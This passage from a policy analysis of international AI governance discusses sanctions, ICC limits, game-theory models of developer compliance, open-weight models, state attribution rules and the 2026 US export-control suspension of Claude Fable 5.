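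The main weakness of Part 9 is that a state may face no penalty for ignoring it. Jordan did not arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited in 2017, although the ICC had issued warrants for him. In 2019 the ICC's appeal judges confirmed that Jordan had broken its obligations, but a majority overturned the decision to report Jordan to the Security Council and the ICC's other member states, and Jordan suffered no penalty.

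States outside the treaty can also interfere. Scheffer recounts that the George W. Bush administration got more than 100 governments to agree not to surrender Americans to the ICC. The wording of these agreements appears to cover company executives. Scheffer, who helped negotiate the provision the agreements rely on, says that it was never meant to protect private businesspeople and that the ICC's judges could disregard the agreements' coverage of them. Still, a government holding an American executive would have to choose between cooperating with the court and honoring its agreement with the United States.

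The third element fits least well. Pearce describes the ICC as a model for "non-state legal persons", but lawyers normally use "legal person" for a company, which the ICC cannot try, so it can only be a model for punishing executives. The threat of prison might well deter a chief executive more than a fine that shareholders would pay. But the company could replace its convicted executive and keep its AI model. The Rome Statute also generally requires intent and knowledge, so it would not cover managers whose carelessness let an AI agent escape from its test environment. Article 46C would be a better starting point for companies that deliberately break the rules, and regulators can fine careless ones without a criminal trial, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act.

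Pearce also wants drafters to learn from the ICC's political history. In September 2025, the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they would leave the court, calling it "an instrument of neo-colonialist repression". They had their own reasons to avoid prosecution, but the charge of bias persists partly because the ICC has found it easier to try people from weak states than from powerful ones. An AI court would face the same charge if it punished small developers in Africa or South-East Asia but could not reach developers in California or Beijing.

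### How the Security Council can list a company

The Security Council can act much faster than a criminal court because it does not have to prove a crime. Under the UN Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to international peace. It can then order sanctions, and all UN members must carry them out. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

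The Council usually sets the criteria for listing in a resolution and leaves the names to a committee of all fifteen members. A government proposes a name with reasons, and the committee adds it if no member objects within a few working days. In 2009, for example, the committee for North Korea listed the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, the country's main arms dealer. Any one of the fifteen members can block a proposal in the committee, so it can be easier to name a company in the resolution itself.

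UN members then have to freeze the company's assets and prevent anyone from supplying it with money or other economic resources. The European Union does this by regulation, which binds every bank and business in the EU. In the United States, the president issues an order and the Treasury enforces it.

For an AI developer, "economic resources" would probably include chips and computing time. A sanctioned developer that rented its computers could lose them within days. One with its own data centre might keep operating for a while if its host state ignored the sanctions, but it would struggle to replace its chips or sell its models abroad.

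The Security Council has never declared an AI developer's work a threat to peace, but it has wide discretion to do so. It has declared terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons threats to peace and imposed sanctions on companies and individuals over them.

### What the Kadi judgments required

In October 2001 the committee on al-Qaeda and the Taliban listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organisation in a network that transferred money for Somalis abroad. The EU froze their assets by regulation. Neither could see the evidence, and the UN had no court where they could appeal.

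Kadi and Al Barakaat sued in the EU's courts, and in September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned them. Tridimas (2009) explains in *Terrorism and the ECJ* that the judges held that Security Council resolutions bind states in international law but cannot take precedence over fundamental rights within the EU. They did not claim any power over the Council itself. The authorities did not have to warn Kadi before freezing his assets, since he could then have moved the money. But they had to give him the reasons soon afterwards, let him reply, and allow a court to review the decision. Al Barakaat won on the same grounds, so organisations can rely on these rights too.

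The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice again ruled in his favour. It required the authorities to back at least one sufficient reason with evidence if the listed person disputed it. *Commission v. Kadi*, a law journal note on the judgment, explains that most of the reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had produced evidence to support them.

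The Security Council had meanwhile created an ombudsperson, who examines requests to leave the al-Qaeda list and recommends whether to grant them. On her recommendation, the committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after eleven years on the list. The Court of Justice still found that this procedure did not provide effective judicial protection. The ombudsperson's mandate covers only one sanctions list, so a list of AI developers would need its own reviewer, preferably a judge who could order a name removed.

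Suppose the Council listed a developer because intelligence suggested that it was secretly training a banned model. To keep the developer's European assets frozen, the EU would have to explain the accusation and satisfy a judge that there was evidence for it. EU judges can look at secret material that the developer cannot see, but the government that collected it might refuse to share it even with them. If that government refused, the EU might have to unfreeze the assets while the UN listing remained in force elsewhere. The standard varies between countries. American courts rejected Kadi's constitutional claims, according to the Charity & Security Network.

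### The host states' veto

The five permanent members of the Security Council are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States and China are the two main host states of AI developers, Britain is home to Google DeepMind, and France is home to Mistral AI. A permanent member does not have to abstain when the Council votes on sanctions against one of its own companies, so the United States could veto a measure against OpenAI, and China could veto one against DeepSeek.

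The Council could more realistically list a developer in a state without a veto, if no permanent member wanted to protect it. The United States and China might both fear a secret project in a third country, or a developer that had escaped its own government's control. In 2017 the United States, China and Russia all voted for severe sanctions against North Korea. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored those sanctions, so the members of an AI treaty would need their own way to check whether states were enforcing a listing.

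## How the number of developers and host states affects workability

The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against their own developers. An AI treaty would also need both governments, but it might not need many others, since few states host a leading developer. An oversight body's designers therefore need to consider both how many developers it must supervise and how many host states must join before it can reach them all. These numbers can be very different. One government's consent would cover twenty developers if all their offices and data centres were in the United States, but the body might need the consent of five governments to supervise a single developer that trained its models in five countries.

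### The count in late 2026

The number of developers and the number of host states both depend on which companies count as frontier developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

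Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This contradicts Brookings' statement that no current model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. If Brookings were right, the law would cover nobody. Epoch AI's table has no compute figures for the leading American models of 2026, so any list of companies above the threshold involves some guesswork. The most likely companies are the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

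Chinese developers appear only at lower thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that models Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek released around the end of 2025 took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴. Their newer models may be larger.

| Threshold | Developers probably above it | Their host states |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue, as in California | Five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (six with Microsoft) | The United States, and Britain for Google DeepMind |
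| 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the EU's AI Act | Seven: the same five, Alibaba and probably Mistral AI | Also China and France |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty | At least ten: the same seven, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek | At least the same four |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds only two developers but doubles the number of host states. A body that used California's threshold would not need China's consent, but it would have no authority over any Chinese developer.

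Host states differ greatly in how much AI computing power they have. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A treaty with the United States alone would cover much more computing power than one with all the other host states.

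The body would also have to deal with companies that are not developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon, which would have to admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Some of the rest could support a new developer, so the body's list of developers might change.

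### Why a small group may need no penalty

A simple game can illustrate how the number of developers affects their willingness to follow a rule. The payoffs are invented and do not describe the real AI market.

Suppose n identical developers share a market worth 1 a year. If they all follow a safety rule, each earns 1/n every year. A developer that breaks the rule takes the whole market for one year and earns nothing afterwards, because the others stop cooperating with it. Developers value later income less, by a discount factor d for each year of delay. If d is 0.8, income a year from now is worth 80% of the same income today, and income in two years is worth 64%.

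Following the rule forever is then worth 1/n + d/n + d²/n + … = 1/(n(1 − d)), while breaking it is worth 1. A developer therefore complies even without a penalty if d ≥ 1 − 1/n. This threshold rises from 0.5 with two developers to 0.95 with twenty.

If an oversight body punishes violations, the value of breaking the rule falls to 1 − x. Here x is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it. Developers then comply if 1/(n(1 − d)) ≥ 1 − x. When d is 0.8, the results are as follows.

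| Developers | Value of complying | Value of breaking the rule without a penalty | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

With ten developers, a body that caught half of all violators would need a fine equal to the whole market's annual income. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is much smaller. If income in the game means turnover, the expected fine at 3% of the violator's turnover would be at most 0.03 of the market's annual income, even if the body caught every violator.

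A small number of developers makes compulsion easier to run and less necessary. An oversight body could keep permanent staff at five companies and get to know their methods. Those five would also have more to lose from a breakdown, since each would have a fifth of the market. With twenty developers, the body would have four times as many to watch and would need heavy penalties to make them comply. Consent also works best with few developers, because five companies could plausibly negotiate one contract with the body.

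But the result for five developers is fragile because they are exactly indifferent between complying and breaking the rule. If they were slightly less patient, with d at 0.7, they would comply only if the expected penalty were at least about 0.33. Developers that believe the next two years will decide who leads the industry may well be that impatient.

### Weak, hidden and decisive defectors

Real developers have unequal market shares, and those with small shares have less to lose by breaking the rule. In the game, a developer complies without a penalty only if its share is at least 1 − d, or 20% when d is 0.8. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If these eight companies were the whole market, the six would have an average share of about 1.5%, and a developer with that share would comply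 only if the expected penalty were at least about 0.92. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because a small developer that broke the rule could hardly take the whole market within a year. But it suggests that the body should worry about trailing companies as well as leading ones.

The game also assumes that everyone notices a violation. If half of all violations stayed secret, and a developer kept its normal share after a secret violation, the largest group that complies without a penalty would fall from five developers to three with d at 0.8.

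Secret training is a realistic concern because governments do not know where all the chips are. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, and chips in unknown places may still be used for ordinary work. But a body that relied on counting chips would start with an incomplete count.

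The most serious omission from the game is the possibility that one violation ends it. Many models of cooperation rely on the threat of later punishment to deter violations. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that a single developer or state might gain so much from breaking an AI agreement that nobody could retaliate. In the game, such a developer would take the whole market every year instead of once. With d at 0.8, that is worth 5, while complying is worth 2.5 even with only two developers.

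If a training run could give a developer an advantage large enough to resist penalties, having only a few developers would offer no protection. An expected penalty of 2.5 would restore the balance in theory, but it might be impossible to collect. The oversight body would have to detect the training run and stop it before the developer gained that advantage. Whether such an advantage is possible is disputed, but anyone who takes the possibility seriously has a reason to want compulsory inspections and halt orders, however few developers there are.

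### The chance that every host state joins

The number of host states affects a treaty differently. Suppose, again for illustration, that each host state joins with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all of them join is then 0.8 raised to the power of the number of host states.

| Host states | Chance that all join | Chance that at least one stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
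| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

On average, 80% of the host states join in every case, but the chance that at least one is missing varies. A missing state matters more if developers can move there. If the body could work with one of ten host states missing, its chance of working would rise from 0.11 to 0.38. It could tolerate the absence more easily if the missing state had few chips and no large developer.

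The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the risk of requiring complete coverage. It takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. About four fifths have done so, but the United States and China have not, and the treaty is still not in force. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring ratification only from the two or three host states it cannot do without.

Host states do not decide independently, however. The United States might refuse any limits that did not bind China, and China might do the same in reverse. If each would certainly join once the other did, the two would act almost as one state, and the chance that both joined could be close to 0.8. But if each waited for the other to go first, both might stay out. A treaty that took effect only after both had ratified it would help, since neither would be bound alone.

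The assumption of equal probabilities is even less realistic. If China joined with probability 0.8 but the United States with probability 0.2, the chance of getting both would be 0.16. Adding or removing smaller states would make much less difference than persuading the United States. An AI treaty would have to offer its most reluctant host state something as valuable as what the coal and steel treaty offered its six founders.

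### What research on group size adds

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can more easily provide something that benefits all their members. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the benefit alone. A large group usually needs compulsion or a separate reward for contributors, because each member's contribution makes little difference and members can enjoy the benefit without paying. For example, an AI developer with 40% of the market might pay for shared safety research because a disaster would hurt its own sales most, while one with 2% would probably leave the cost to others.

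The political scientist Kenneth Oye made a related argument about states in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). As the number of states grows, it becomes harder to identify who has broken an agreement and to punish the violator without hurting everyone else. When there are only two states, the one that is cheated knows whom to blame and can respond, but if one of twenty cheats, each of the others may wait for somebody else to act. His argument supports the game's main result and adds that the penalty may become less credible as the group grows.

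Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so every member must prefer staying in to leaving. It concludes that such a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each state acting alone. When cooperation would achieve a great deal more, each state is strongly tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint.

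Plans for AI so far fit Barrett's pattern. More than 30 leaders have endorsed the undemanding September appeal, but no government has adopted MIRI's draft treaty. These cases are weak evidence for the pattern, because governments may doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify the treaty's stricter terms.

Barrett's result also depends on members having no good way to punish states that stay out. The treaty on ozone-depleting substances restricted trade with non-members, and he has argued that this helped it gain wide membership. Restricting access to chips could do the same for an AI treaty, but it would not work against the states that control the chips.

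The three authors wrote about people and states, and only some of their reasoning applies to companies. A developer's host state can punish it even if the other developers do nothing, whereas a state that leaves a treaty normally faces no higher authority. Once the host states have joined, an oversight body could therefore manage more developers than one might expect from Olson's or Oye's arguments. The three authors' theories apply best to the problem of getting the host states to join.

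### Three regimes for different numbers

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three arrangements that governments could design for AI with military uses. The arrangements differ in how many developers and states may stay near the frontier.

The arrangement with the strongest precedent, called NPT+, would copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it and prevent it from spreading. Other states would receive some of its benefits in return, perhaps by using the models over the internet. Because there would be few members, they could more easily work out who had broken a norm. They could also deny technology to outsiders without their consent, as the United States has done with its export controls on chips.

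An agreement that limited advanced AI to a few states would keep the numbers of developers and host states small, but it would give an oversight body little power over the companies that most need oversight. American and Chinese developers could continue much as before, since their governments would be members. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that such a regime would be enough if the incentive to take dangerous risks fell as AI improved, as it did for the nuclear powers once they could survive a first strike and had little use for more warheads. If the incentive stayed high, a smaller group of developers could still cause a disaster, though probably later.

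Verification would reach those developers, because states or an international agency would set limits on AI development and check that everyone observed them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers did ban biological weapons in the 1970s, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the ban has no verification provisions.

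Limits on development could also increase the number of developers near the frontier. If the leaders had to stop at a certain level, others would catch up, and more companies could then gain by cheating. In the game, this would be like moving from five developers to ten, so an oversight body would need stronger powers as its limits began to work.

An international monopoly would reduce the number of frontier developers to one. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a company's training run was safe, because any large run outside the monopoly would be a violation. In 1946, the United States considered a similar plan for atomic energy, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which failed. Whoever controlled the monopoly would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the monopoly could keep its computers in a vulnerable place, so that any major power could destroy them if somebody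 misused the monopoly.

A monopoly makes the problem of supervising developers much smaller, but host states would have to give up frontier development by companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba, not merely let inspectors in. Each state would probably be much less likely to join than it would be to join a treaty on inspections. If each state's chance of joining fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance that two host states both joined would fall from 0.64 to 0.09.

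Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which regime is most feasible. There are now two main host states and between five and ten developers, which favours starting with verification of a few developers. At that scale, verification would be hard to negotiate but manageable to run.

### When training becomes cheaper

These numbers may grow. In April 2025 there were two publicly available models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about thirty above 10²⁵, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about thirty notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from ten to eighty, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

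The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models in these forecasts, because one developer can release several models a year. Even so, under a fixed threshold, a body that oversees a handful of developers would gradually come to regulate much of the industry.

The body could instead set a threshold relative to the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, only about eleven notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest. That would keep the work manageable, but only because the body would stop overseeing models that had been above the threshold a few years earlier. Those models would be no less dangerous than before, and better methods could make new models trained with the same computing power more capable.

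A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Grok 4 but miss Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which performed about as well some six months later. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one eighty-sixth of its estimate for Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms are one of the weaknesses of his plan.

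### When anyone can download the model

Kimi K2.5 is also open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters and anyone can download, run and modify it. Estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones depend on what researchers measure. The latest, from October 2026, is six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's latest figure for general capabilities, from May, is four months.

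Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months.

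An open release multiplies the number of people an oversight body would have to reach, from one developer to anyone with suitable hardware, who can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could create working attacks from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 per attack.

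Once an open model has been released, a halt order cannot recall the copies. AISI describes the risk of misuse from open models with dangerous capabilities as "persistent and irreversible". Regulators would have to use any power over such a model before its release, while the number of companies involved is still small. Governments have been slow to do so. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

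The number of open-weight developers could also fall. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding difficulties before others, possibly before the end of 2026. Fewer developers would be easier to supervise, though a government that valued these companies might pay to keep them going.

A host state's absence from the treaty weakens oversight more when its developers release open weights. Members can at least try to keep a closed developer's products off their markets, whereas people in every member state can download an open-weight model. An editorial from The Economist, reprinted by Mint, argues that the United States could ban Chinese open-weight models, but that China's large home market would keep the developers in business.

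A treaty that covered American developers but not Chinese ones would mainly delay the release of dangerous models. If it stopped an American developer from releasing one, a Chinese developer might publish a similar model four to eight months later. The delay might be longer, because some developers train their models on the outputs of the best closed models and would have less to copy. Governments and companies could use that time to repair vulnerable software, but preventing the Chinese release would still require China's consent.

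## How state ownership and state direction change jurisdiction

An AI treaty usually treats a host state and its developer as separate parties, each able to agree or refuse, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi own or control the main developers on their territory. In June 2026 the US government owned no part of Anthropic, but a single letter from it led to the company's newest models going offline the same day. An oversight body therefore has to know whether a developer is acting for itself or for its state, because this affects who is responsible for a violation, whose agreement counts and what a court can enforce.

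### When a developer's conduct counts as its state's

A state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. It may have a duty to supervise them, as sponsoring states do in seabed mining, but it breaches that duty only if it supervises them poorly. The rules of attribution determine when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). International courts treat most of the text as a statement of customary law, although it is not a treaty.

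Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armies and regional governments. Whatever they do in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if it is commercial. If the US Department of Energy trained a model above a treaty's limit, the United States itself would have broken the treaty. This would be true even if the researchers had ignored their orders, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority.

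Article 5 covers other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are using it. A private company that guards prisoners is a common example. A developer might fall under this article if a statute gave it the power to license other companies' models, but the article would not cover its own training runs.

Article 8 matters most for private developers. It covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts apply it strictly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, arming and training the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because responsibility required control of the particular operations in which the rebels committed them. By this standard, a government that subsidised a developer or bought most of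 its services would not be responsible for a banned training run, but one that ordered the run would be.

If a government owns all of a company's shares but leaves decisions to the managers, the company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. If the government uses its votes to make the company start a banned training run, the run probably counts as the state's. An oversight body may struggle to prove that the government directed the run, since a minister can give such an instruction by telephone.

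### State-owned companies as investors

When state-owned companies sue foreign governments, arbitrators have had to decide whether the real claimant is the company or the state that owns it. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) cannot hear disputes between two states. In 1997 Československá obchodní banka (CSOB), a Czech bank, brought an ICSID claim to make Slovakia cover the losses of a company that had taken over some of the bank's bad loans. The Czech Republic owned more than 65% of CSOB and Slovakia owned about 24%. Slovakia argued that its real opponent was the Czech state.

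ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* (1999) rejected this argument. It held that a state-owned company counts as an investor unless it is acting as the government's agent or performing an "essentially governmental function". The arbitrators applied this test to the nature of the bank's activities, not their purpose. CSOB had spent decades carrying out foreign transactions that the communist state wanted, but the work consisted of lending money and collecting debts, as any commercial bank does. The same reasoning covered cleaning up its accounts before privatisation, even though privatisation was government policy. CSOB won the case in 2004.

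In 2017 another tribunal applied the same test to Beijing Urban Construction Group, a Chinese state company. It let the company sue Yemen over an airport terminal because the company had worked there as an ordinary building contractor.

Most state-owned AI developers would probably count as companies under this test. Training a model and selling access to it are commercial activities, even if the government's main motive is national prestige. But a test that ignores purpose works less well for AI than for banking, because a state developer training a model to carry out cyberattacks would use much the same chips, code and staff as a private company training a coding assistant. An AI treaty would do better to cover both kinds of developer than to make the oversight body decide which kind it faces.

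### State immunity and its commercial exception

State immunity limits when the courts of one country can judge another state or an entity acting for it. Most countries recognise a commercial exception, which lets people sue a foreign state over its business activities. China resisted this exception for decades but adopted it in a law that took effect in January 2024, so both main host states now recognise it.

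Countries differ on when a state-owned company is immune from suit. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a company shares a foreign state's immunity if the state directly owns a majority of its shares. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to extend this to companies that a state owned through another company. A company can also qualify as an organ of the state. A developer 40% owned by a foreign government would therefore normally have no immunity in the United States, while one that the government directly owned 60% of could claim immunity for anything that was not commercial. In Britain, a state-owned company that is legally separate from the state is immune only when it exercises sovereign authority.

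Selling a chatbot is clearly commercial, but training a model for an intelligence agency is harder to classify. American law, like the CSOB decision, classifies an activity by its nature rather than its purpose. Judges might still regard intelligence work as governmental.

A state's property has its own immunity from seizure. Courts can generally seize a foreign state's commercial property but not its embassies or military equipment. They might take servers that a state developer rents out to customers, but not the chips in a defence ministry's data centre. Immunity does not prevent an international tribunal from deciding a dispute that the state has agreed to submit, but it can stop the oversight body from enforcing the decision through a national court. States could waive this immunity in advance in an AI treaty.

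### Four kinds of developer

Together, these rules give different results for private developers, private developers under state direction, partly state-owned developers and state agencies.

| Developer | Who answers for a violation | Who can consent | What an oversight body can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private** | The developer, under national law or a contract; the state only for poor supervision | The developer and the host state, separately | Fines and orders, through national courts |
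| **Private, under state direction** | The developer, and the state for what it directed | Both, but the state can order the developer to break its agreement | Fines on the developer; other states can bring claims against its government |
| **Partly state-owned** | The developer, and the state if it used its influence to cause the violation | Both, though the state may control the developer's decision | Usually the same as for a private developer, unless immunity applies |
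| **State agency** | The state | The state alone | What the state has agreed to; very little against its non-commercial property |

Working for a government does not usually give a private company that government's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued it over the hacking of users' phones. A US appeals court rejected the defence in 2021, and a jury later awarded damages. A developer that broke a treaty on its government's orders probably could not claim immunity either. But if it obeyed the oversight body instead, it might be committing a crime at home.

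The International Seabed Authority applies one set of rules to almost all these kinds of contractor. It has contracts with private companies such as NORI, state-owned China Minmetals, Germany's federal geological institute, and the governments of India and South Korea. Contract disputes can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber whether the contractor is a state, a state enterprise or a private company. Euratom's rules also apply to nuclear operators regardless of who owns them.

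An AI oversight body could copy this. However, a government that lost before the Chamber would have to enforce the judgment against itself.

### Who owns the leading developers

Private investors own the leading American developers. Meta and Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, are publicly traded. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026. OpenAI's largest shareholders include Microsoft and a non-profit foundation. Some foreign states hold small stakes through investment funds, including Abu Dhabi in OpenAI and Qatar in Anthropic. The US government influences these developers mainly through regulation and contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

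State ownership varies among China's AI developers. Most of Alibaba's shareholders are private investors, many of them foreign, but city governments' funds have invested in Z.ai, and China Telecom, a state-owned company, trains its own large models. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it says that everyone in China expects the Communist Party to be a shareholder in such companies. Even a tiny stake can bring influence. In 2021 a fund with links to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

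Chinese law also gives the state power over developers in which it has no stake. Developers must register chatbots with the regulator before offering them to the public, and a 2017 law requires all organisations to support intelligence work. These general duties mean that China could direct a developer at short notice, but under Article 8 they do not make everything a developer does the conduct of the Chinese state.

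The Gulf developers are closest to their governments. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, which the crown prince chairs. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser chairs G42, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a government research centre. Its Falcon 180B, from 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the treaty had been in force and the United Arab Emirates had joined it, training Falcon 180B would probably have been a violation by the state itself.

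### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of state direction so far involved a private American company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the company received an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all users.

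The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It replied that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

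On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

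The directive came from the Commerce Department, so it was an act of the United States under Article 4. Anthropic was following instructions when it cut off foreign users, so Article 8 would probably attribute that conduct to the United States too. Cutting off Americans went further than the directive. Anthropic considered it necessary for compliance, and The Economist thought, in an editorial reprinted by Mint, that the administration had known the directive would amount to a complete ban. Attribution applies to particular conduct, so the directive did not make the United States responsible for Anthropic's training runs or other products.

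For international oversight, the most important words in the directive are "any foreign national". Most of an oversight body's inspectors would be foreign nationals, so a similar order would shut them out even if the developer had consented by contract to admit them. To prevent this, the United States would have to promise in the treaty not to use export controls against inspectors.

The government has influenced other releases without a formal order. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a June executive order on voluntary testing had in effect created compulsory licensing, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks developers comply with such requests partly because they fear something worse and partly because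 their own models alarm them. These requests are hard to assess under the rules on attribution, because a court would have to decide whether the company had followed an instruction or made its own choice, as it would with the White House's request to withhold models from Britain's testing institute.

### Government shareholdings and nationalisation plans

The US government has been buying into companies at an unusual rate. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including some that give the government only the right to buy shares later. The largest is a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. By early December 2026, no completed deal with a leading AI developer had been publicly reported.

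There have been several proposals for one:

- In early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take half of the big AI companies, as Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, reported. Companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, and a public fund would hold these with votes and board seats, according to Daily Maverick.
- On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan.
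- In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI was discussing a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to a public fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.
- On 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

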